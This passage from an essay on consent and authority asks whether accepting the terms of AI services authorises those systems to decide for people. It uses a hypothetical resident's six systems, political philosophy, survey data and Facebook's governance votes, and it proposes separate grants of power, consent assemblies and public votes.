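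A woman who buys every house in a village, one at a time, from willing sellers has wronged nobody. She may charge rent, but she may not fine the villagers for staying out late. Her fair purchases make her the owner of the houses without giving the villagers a duty to obey her. Similarly, an AI company that won all its customers honestly would have wronged nobody, but the public would have no duty to obey it.

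### Terms of service as public law

In *The New Social Contracts*, an essay on the legal site Lawfare, Woods (2024) argues that terms of service have become something like public law for the internet. Platforms' content rules determine much of what Americans can say online. In cases about police access to cloud storage, courts have held that users who agreed to the provider's terms gave up their reasonable expectation of privacy, and with it their Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches by the state. Woods also notes that Meta has a continuing contract with more than 80% of the country.

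Terms of service can therefore resemble statutes in reach and effect. But voters can try to change a statute by removing legislators, whereas a user who dislikes a platform's rules can usually only leave.

Woods considers users' failure to read clickwraps a side issue. He argues that big firms have made their terms clearer, and says of users that "the problem is that they are fine with the terms". Clearer terms are weak evidence of this when so few people open them, and experiments on fine print suggest that some users who seem content have only concluded that complaining is useless. But his argument does not depend on users being content. Even if every user read the terms and liked them, the rules would still shape a whole society, and contract law barely addresses that effect because it deals mainly with the two parties to a deal.

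Woods proposes using the public policy doctrine, which lets a court refuse to enforce a contract that conflicts with the law and policy of its jurisdiction. Individual users have little reason to bring such a case and may lack legal standing, so he suggests that state attorneys general sue on the public's behalf. He admits to some unease about this solution, since he normally dislikes judges second-guessing private bargains. On his account, a court could strike down a private agreement that undermined the First or Fourth Amendment even if 300 million people had signed it. If he is right, American law already rejects something close to the fifth premise, because a firm's terms remain subject to public law however many people accept them.

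### What people say when somebody asks them

Researchers can also ask people whether they want AI systems to govern them. In Round 9 of its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project, which collects public views on AI, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like their community's decisions handled. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to make these decisions for them, and 8.4% wanted another person to. Almost half (49.7%) chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide.

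Other questions included the assumption that AI decides more accurately than people. Even so, 65.8% said it should never decide "the rules everyone lives under", and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. Respondents were much more favourable to AI as an assistant. For help with decisions about local services, for example, 46.7% chose AI and 35.8% chose a human.

In the same survey, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. That is ten times the share who wanted an AI to decide for them, so many people evidently distinguish being good at a job from being entitled to it. The exact figure should be treated with caution because other sources give different ones. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports nearly 38% from an earlier round, when the comparison was with government representatives.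 Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of the year, gives 58% for local elected representatives.

The sample was not representative. The organisers recruited people online, and two-thirds were under 35. But young, urban internet users have presumably clicked "I agree" more often than most, so their reluctance counts more strongly against reading such clicks as a wish for AI rule. Trust in the technology also may not extend to its owners. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, participants at a workshop on AI and democracy heard survey evidence that people trust AI more than their political leaders but do not trust AI companies.

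A survey cannot establish whether anybody has consented. Simmons distinguishes consent as an attitude of approval from consent as an act that changes rights and duties. A man who regrets promising to pay a debt still owes it, and admiring a government does not amount to agreeing to obey it. Even if 90% of respondents had welcomed rule by AI, they would only have expressed approval. The survey does show that people can use AI services every day without wanting AI to govern them, so their use is poor evidence even of approval.

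### Authority that needs no consent

Simmons thinks Locke confused consenting to a government with accepting benefits from it. People who use the roads and enjoy police protection do not thereby consent to anything, but they may owe something in return. The philosophers H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls turned this idea into a principle of fair play. When people cooperate in a scheme that benefits them all and restrict their own freedom to keep it going, anyone who accepts the benefits ought to do her share. Rawls added that the scheme must be just. In Simmons's example, a softball team of nine friends raises money by collecting old newspapers. One of them plays but never helps collect, and the others can fairly complain, even if he never promised to help.

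This principle might apply to Irene's work. She has most Sundays free because her colleagues take their turns, so she probably ought to take hers. But she owes this to her colleagues, and would owe it just as much if a manager had drawn up the rota on paper. If the scheduler gave her every Sunday shift, the scheme would no longer be fair and the obligation would weaken or disappear. The principle does little to justify the authority of the purchasing agent, whose maker sells her a service, and less to justify that of the rent triage, because Walter and Irene are still waiting to hear whether they will get a benefit.

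Fair play also depends on what counts as accepting a benefit. Hart required only that a person had benefited, while Rawls required her to have accepted the benefits. In Simmons's illustration of the difference, a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and cleverer. The man has benefited without accepting anything. If an AI system made Walter's city run better, he would also benefit involuntarily, and it is doubtful that he would owe obedience in return.

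Raz proposed a different basis for authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his view, one party normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons she already has by following the first party's directions than by judging for herself. A woman with diabetes has good reason to keep her blood sugar steady. If her pump does this better than she can, she has reason to follow its dosing, whether or not she has consented.

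The insurer's claims system would have trouble passing Raz's test. Irene's reasons concern her health, and software built to save the insurer money is unlikely to help her act on them. The rent triage has a better chance, because Raz did not limit people's reasons to self-interest. Residents have reason to want help to reach those who need it most. If the software identifies these people more reliably than overworked officials do, residents may have reason to accept its ranking, even if it puts them near the bottom. To show this, the city would have to compare the software's rankings with careful human decisions and find out what happened to the people it turned away.

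Raz's test applies person by person and subject by subject, so it would not give AI a general right to rule. A system could have authority over most patients about their doses, but not over a specialist who knows better. Raz also allowed that in some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. The respondents who would never let an AI make everyone's rules, however accurate it was, may have had something like this in mind. Critics object that good judgement does not by itself give anyone the right to command. Irene should perhaps listen to a neighbour who understands pensions better than she does, but he has no right to order her to change her savings.

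A third approach keeps some of the language of consent. *Normative consent and authority* defends the idea that if a person would be wrong to refuse consent to an authority, her refusal has no force and she is under that authority as though she had agreed. The essay also considers the objection that a person cannot wrongly refuse something nobody has proposed. This objection would arise in Irene's case, since nobody has ever asked her to accept rule by AI.

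If one of these arguments succeeds for a particular system, Irene may have to accept the result even though she never agreed to it. But the argument would work equally well if she had never clicked on anything, and it would apply to Walter too. The councillor should then stop telling Irene that she agreed. He would have to show that the scheme is fair or that the software decides well, and residents could check and dispute either claim.

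## What would count as authorising AI decision-making

Irene's six acceptances give nobody a right to run her life. But people may still want software to make some decisions, and somebody has to be able to authorise it. According to Levinson and Pozen, lawmakers and reformers respond in four ways when consent stops working. They can accept a thinner notion of consent, stop relying on it, tighten the rules that protect it, or change the conditions in which people give it. Each response suggests different rules for AI services.

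### Accepting thin consent

American law mostly treats a click as consent, even though everybody knows how little it means. Levinson and Pozen find the same approach in criminal courts, which accept guilty pleas from defendants who had little real choice. They see two reasons for it. Poor consent still leaves people some room to pursue their own interests, and a higher standard may be too burdensome. In 1970 Chief Justice Warren Burger warned that American courts could cope only if at least 90% of defendants pleaded guilty. Online shops would have a similar problem if they had to prove that each customer understood the terms.

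This is a fair defence of the click that lets Irene's purchasing agent buy detergent, but it works badly for the rent triage. Levinson and Pozen object that a diluted standard defeats both purposes of consent, which are to serve people's interests and respect their choices. If the law counted Irene's compulsory tick as consent, the councillor would have a better record to cite, but Irene would have no more say than before.

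### Limits that nobody can waive

A legislature can also stop relying on consent and regulate outcomes directly. Levinson and Pozen think that whether it should depends on why consent matters in the particular area. Sex without consent would be barbaric whatever else the law required, but in data privacy consent mainly serves other goals, which bans and duties might achieve better. They think the case for relying on consent is weakest where consent is only a means to an end and regularly fails to achieve that end.

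Irene's systems include both kinds. A program that spends her money or writes in her name acts for her, and no regulator can give it permission on her behalf. The insurer's software does not act for her. She needs it to judge her claim correctly and fairly, and a law could require that without her consent. For example, the law could require a clinician to review every refusal to cover treatment and prevent customers from signing this protection away.

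Such limits override people who would have chosen differently. If the clinicians' reviews added 40 dollars a year to every premium, even customers who would rather keep the money would pay it. An outright ban restricts people more. For example, a law against software making medical decisions would take the automatic insulin pump away from a patient who understood and wanted it. Rules that guarantee a remedy, such as a review, are therefore easier to defend than rules that forbid a service.

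People's views of these limits also depend on who would set them. Levinson and Pozen point out that consent became popular partly because people distrust the alternatives, including government. A regulator that is too close to the insurers could set a weak limit and leave customers without protection or choice.

### Asking for the power separately

The third response is to keep consent and improve it, as the GDPR tries to do. For AI services, the most direct improvement would be a separate-grant rule, under which accepting a service would count as granting decision-making power only if the provider had asked for that power separately and plainly.

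Under this rule, Irene's first click would still form a contract with the maker of the purchasing agent. But before the agent could accept subscriptions for her, the maker would have to ask her separately, with a question such as "May the agent sign you up for subscriptions costing up to 20 dollars a month?" In the same request, the maker would have to tell her who pays for mistakes and how she can take the power back. If she ignored the request, the agent would carry on without the new power. The rule would also stop the insurer from relying on three words on the ninth page of a renewal form.

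The rule fails where Irene cannot refuse. Her employer could put the question in large type on an empty screen, and she would still say yes because she needs to see her shifts. Levinson and Pozen make a similar point about laws that require affirmative consent to sex. These laws may do a lot of good, but they do not remove the pressures that lead some women to say yes while wishing they were free to say no. Levinson and Pozen doubt that better consent rules are enough mainly because such rules improve the request without changing the imbalance of power behind it.

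Providers could also evade the rule by calling a decision a recommendation. As in the *SCHUFA* credit-scoring case, courts would have to ask how heavily people rely on the software's output.

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes "consent fatigue", in which people who face frequent and complicated requests become desensitised to them. A spam filter makes hundreds of small decisions a week, and a rule that required separate authorisation for each kind would soon produce another banner that people close without reading. The rule should probably cover only decisions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse, such as those about credit, work, medical treatment and housing. Someone would have to decide which decisions qualify, and providers would argue for a short list.

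Lawmakers could avoid some requests by requiring that features which make decisions start switched off. People who do not care would not have to answer, but a provider could keep prompting them. Suppose users in a hurry have a 5% chance of accepting each prompt by mistake. After 20 prompts, about 64% of them will have accepted at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). The rule would therefore need to limit repeat prompts, like the four-month pause that the Council of the EU wants for cookie requests.

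Protective features, such as spam filters, should still be on by default. The rule also works only for systems that a provider can switch on for one person at a time. The city cannot leave its triage off for Irene unless it still employs officials to read her application.

### Keeping refusal affordable

Levinson and Pozen prefer to change the background conditions, by weakening the stronger party or strengthening the weaker one. A right to leave does little for people who have no practical alternative. In *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World*, Lemley argues that "take it or leave it" terms become much worse when leaving is not a practical option. He has only one water company, and he can choose between only two kinds of smartphone software, whose makers have little need to compete over their terms.

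Lemley wants courts to be more receptive to the argument that a customer had no effective choice, in concentrated markets and in industries where every firm uses similar terms. He also wants American regulators to stop assuming that anyone who clicked a button made an informed choice. Regulators could approve mergers on the condition that the companies drop their arbitration clauses. His point about similar terms also applies to software. If Irene can choose among four insurers but all four license the same claims system, changing insurer will not get her a different decision.

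Exit can also become expensive without anyone blocking it. Suppose a bank's advice desk costs 300,000 dollars a year to run. If 30,000 customers use it, that is 10 dollars each. If all but 1,000 switch to the AI adviser, it is 300 dollars each, and the bank has a good business reason to close the desk. Keeping it affordable would mean making other customers, or taxpayers, pay for a service that most of them do not use. That is easier to justify for banking or help with rent than for an app that orders detergent.

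Irene cannot realistically bargain with her employer alone, but a union might be able to. It could negotiate two weeks' notice of shifts for staff and the right for a manager to overrule the scheduler. Levinson and Pozen favour this kind of collective power but acknowledge a "consent–consent tradeoff", in which workers gain a say as a group but lose some of their say as individuals. The new notice period would also bind a colleague who liked picking up shifts at the last minute.

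American law has recently favoured the individual over the group. In *Janus* (2018), the Supreme Court held that public-sector unions cannot charge fees to employees who have not agreed to pay them. Levinson and Pozen read the ruling as putting those employees' individual consent above their ability to consent collectively.

### Consent assemblies

Users of an AI service rarely know one another, so they cannot easily form a union. Kyi and colleagues propose a "consent assembly", in which randomly chosen people would decide about the use of personal data on everyone's behalf.

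A regulator or a company would start a consent assembly by submitting a written request that describes what it wants to do with the data, why, and the possible consequences. The process is modelled on citizens' assemblies, whose organisers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random. From those who accept, they draw a panel of perhaps 30 to 200 that resembles the population in age, gender and social background. Organisers of a consent assembly might also balance its members by how much they care about privacy, and pay for childcare and time off work.

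Assembly members would hear from companies and independent experts, then discuss the request with a neutral facilitator. They would consider one purpose at a time, such as measuring whether advertisements work, because a separate assembly for every company would be impractical. They could accept the use, accept it with conditions or reject it. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support. A regulator or firm that did not follow a recommendation would have to explain why. New members would reconsider the matter when the technology or the law changed, and individuals could opt out of the collective decision.

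Nobody has tested this proposal. Kyi and colleagues developed the idea, invented two cases and had one outside expert review them. In one case, an assembly lets websites use data about visitors' behaviour to improve their design, but not to run advertising experiments on them. In the other, a start-up wants to buy photographs that people uploaded to various platforms and train an image generator on them. The assembly refuses because the uploaders could not have foreseen this use. The researchers chose both outcomes, so the cases illustrate the procedure but are not evidence of what real members would decide.

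The evidence about ordinary citizens' assemblies is better. Kyi and colleagues cite research finding that members deliberate well and are hard for elites to manipulate. In one study, three-quarters of the policies assemblies proposed had the support of more than 90% of members. But assemblies usually only advise. In Ireland, they discussed same-sex marriage and abortion, and the whole electorate then decided both questions in referendums.

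It is doubtful whether an assembly's decision counts as consent. A hundred people who resemble Irene cannot consent on her behalf to an operation or to the sharing of her letters. Kyi and colleagues concede that the GDPR emphasises individual choice, and suggest that assemblies might fit it better if they recommended defaults that each person could change. This more modest proposal seems stronger, because a panel of informed strangers has less reason than Irene's provider to choose her settings badly, even though it has no special right to choose them.

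Companies could try to capture an assembly, as Kyi and colleagues acknowledge. A neutral organiser would not fully prevent this, because a company could, for example, ask a new assembly after a refusal. Suppose 60% of the public would support a proposal after hearing the evidence, and that members vote independently. A random assembly of 100 would almost never reach 75% support, but an assembly of 15, the size of some smaller citizens' councils, would reach it by luck about 9% of the time. With ten assemblies of 15, a company would have roughly a 61% chance of at least one approval. An assembly therefore needs to be fairly large, and its refusals need to remain binding long enough to prevent repeated attempts.

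### Facebook's three votes

Facebook's users have already voted on its terms. In early 2009 the company gave itself the right to keep using people's information after they had left. EPIC's *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012), a notice by an American privacy group, reports that 150,000 users joined a protest group and the company withdrew the change. That February, Facebook (2009) announced that users would vote on its governing documents, and that the result would be binding if more than 30% of active users took part. The vote did not cover product launches, so under the same rule today, users could vote on the wording of the terms but not on whether to add an AI assistant.

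Three votes followed. The table gives the size and result of each, with the turnout that would have made it binding.

| Vote | Users who voted | Turnout | Voters needed | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | About 0.3% | 60 million | 74% for the new terms | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | 270 million | 87% for keeping the old terms | Adopted the new ones |
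| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.06% | 318 million | 88% for keeping the old terms | Adopted the new ones and ended voting |

Users had little reason to take part in Facebook's 2009 governance vote. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) estimated that it took an hour just to work out how the old and new documents differed. Facebook treated the result as valid despite the low turnout, and the Associated Press (2009) reported that the company would consider lowering the turnout threshold for later votes.

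Schrage (2012), Facebook's vice president for communications and public policy, wrote in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* that the site governance process had not changed since 2009, although the number of users had grown from 200 million to more than 900 million. He also argued that regulators had since created a new layer of accountability, including regular privacy audits under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. He had a point, because a regulator, unlike an advisory vote, can compel a company to act.

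Later changes went to a vote only if at least 7,000 users commented on the proposal. Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos found in *A Democracy called Facebook?* that only two of the eleven proposals subject to this rule got that far. The privacy activist Max Schrems set up a website to gather the comments that forced the vote of June 2012. That November, Facebook proposed to abolish voting because it thought the system rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality, according to AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012). The same package changed message filters and combined people's Facebook and Instagram data, and users had to accept or reject it as a whole.

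In the December vote, 589,141 users chose to keep the existing documents. Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, wrote that fewer than 1% of users had taken part, despite "substantial efforts" to inform them through emails and news feeds. Engelmann and colleagues studied 5,269 comments from around the time of the vote and found that many users complained they had not known about it. Some found the notice in a spam folder the day after voting closed. Facebook knew how to raise turnout, because a 2010 experiment on 61 million of its users had shown that messages on the site could increase voting in the congressional elections.

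Low turnout might mean that most users were apathetic, but it could equally mean that they never saw the notice, or realised that one vote among a billion would change nothing. Under the turnout threshold, all these people counted as leaving the decision to Facebook. The threshold also gave supporters of the change a reason not to vote, since each vote brought the result slightly closer to binding the company. It mattered only when users disagreed with Facebook. In 2009 a turnout of 0.3% was enough for Facebook to adopt its own proposal, but three years later no realistic number of objections could stop the company.

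The objectors had no clear mandate either. They were self-selected and made up about one in 1,800 users. If their vote had been binding, a small organised group could have set the terms for a billion people. A fairer rule would have kept the old terms when too few people voted, at least for changes that took rights away from users. But with turnouts this low, that rule might have prevented Facebook from ever updating its terms. A random panel avoids this problem because it needs only a few dozen people, and organisers can pay them for their time.

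### Voting while there is still a choice

A public vote could fail to authorise AI systems, even with a high turnout, if it came too late. Suppose Irene's city closes its housing advice desk, lets its experienced officials go, and three years later asks residents whether to keep the triage software. Without it, applicants would wait 14 months for a decision. A 90% vote to keep the software would show that residents prefer it to that wait, but not whether they would have chosen it over the old desk.

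The city should therefore ask voters before it dismantles the alternative, and put a working alternative with a budget on the ballot. It could also make the software's authority expire unless the council votes to renew it, so that inaction would no longer keep the system in place. Renewals can become a formality, though. A sudden lapse could also leave people without help, so officials would need to be ready to take over.

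Levinson and Pozen add that democracy needs the losers of any vote to accept defeat, and that they do so partly because they expect another chance to win. Residents who vote against the triage can accept losing if they may be able to reverse the decision in four years, but they have much less reason to accept it if the city will no longer be able to manage without the software by then.

No single ballot could cover the whole arrangement Irene complained about. The city can decide about its own triage, but national or state law governs her insurer, bank and employer. A legislature could set rules for all of them, such as a duty to pause automatic penalties while someone disputes the decision that caused them. Such a duty, unlike any of the separate grants of authority, would have stopped the chain of events in March of the sixth year, when one system's output led the next to act against her.

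### Irene's six acceptances, sorted

Applied to Irene, these designs separate what each system may keep doing from what it needs further authority to do.

| System | What may continue | What needs a separate decision | Whose decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | Sorting mail and drafting replies | Hiding messages or sending replies in her name | Irene's |
| Purchasing agent | Buying household goods within her budget | Borrowing, or accepting subscriptions for her | Irene's |
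| Bank's adviser | Giving advice | Setting her overdraft | Irene's, within limits set by law |
| Shift scheduler | Drafting a rota for a manager to approve | Fixing her hours without a manager | Her employer's, by agreement with staff and within employment law |
| Insurer's claims system | Paying claims | Refusing treatment | A legislature's or regulator's |
| Rent triage | Nothing on the strength of her tick | Ranking applications | The city council's, under public law |

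Only her click for the purchasing agent can count as authorisation more or less as it is, and only for the shopping she installed the agent to do. The email assistant may stay on because sorting and drafting do little harm and she can switch it off, but its maker should not say that she agreed to it. The bank can fairly ask her to let software set her overdraft if she can refuse and have a person set it instead at a similar price.

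Irene's employer can use the scheduler to draft a rota without her consent, because it already has authority over her hours. Her ticking a box adds nothing to that authority, and the staff's agreement would count for much more. The insurer can pay claims automatically without asking anyone, because prompt payment rarely harms customers. It needs public rules before it lets software refuse claims, and those rules should not depend on what a customer signed.

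The city should remove the tick box from its rent form. It could instead tell applicants that software ranks them, name the council decision that allows this, and explain how to ask an official to review the result. Irene's neighbour Walter, who applies on paper, would have the same rights. If Irene complained at another meeting, the councillor would have to defend the council's decision, and she could vote against him for it.
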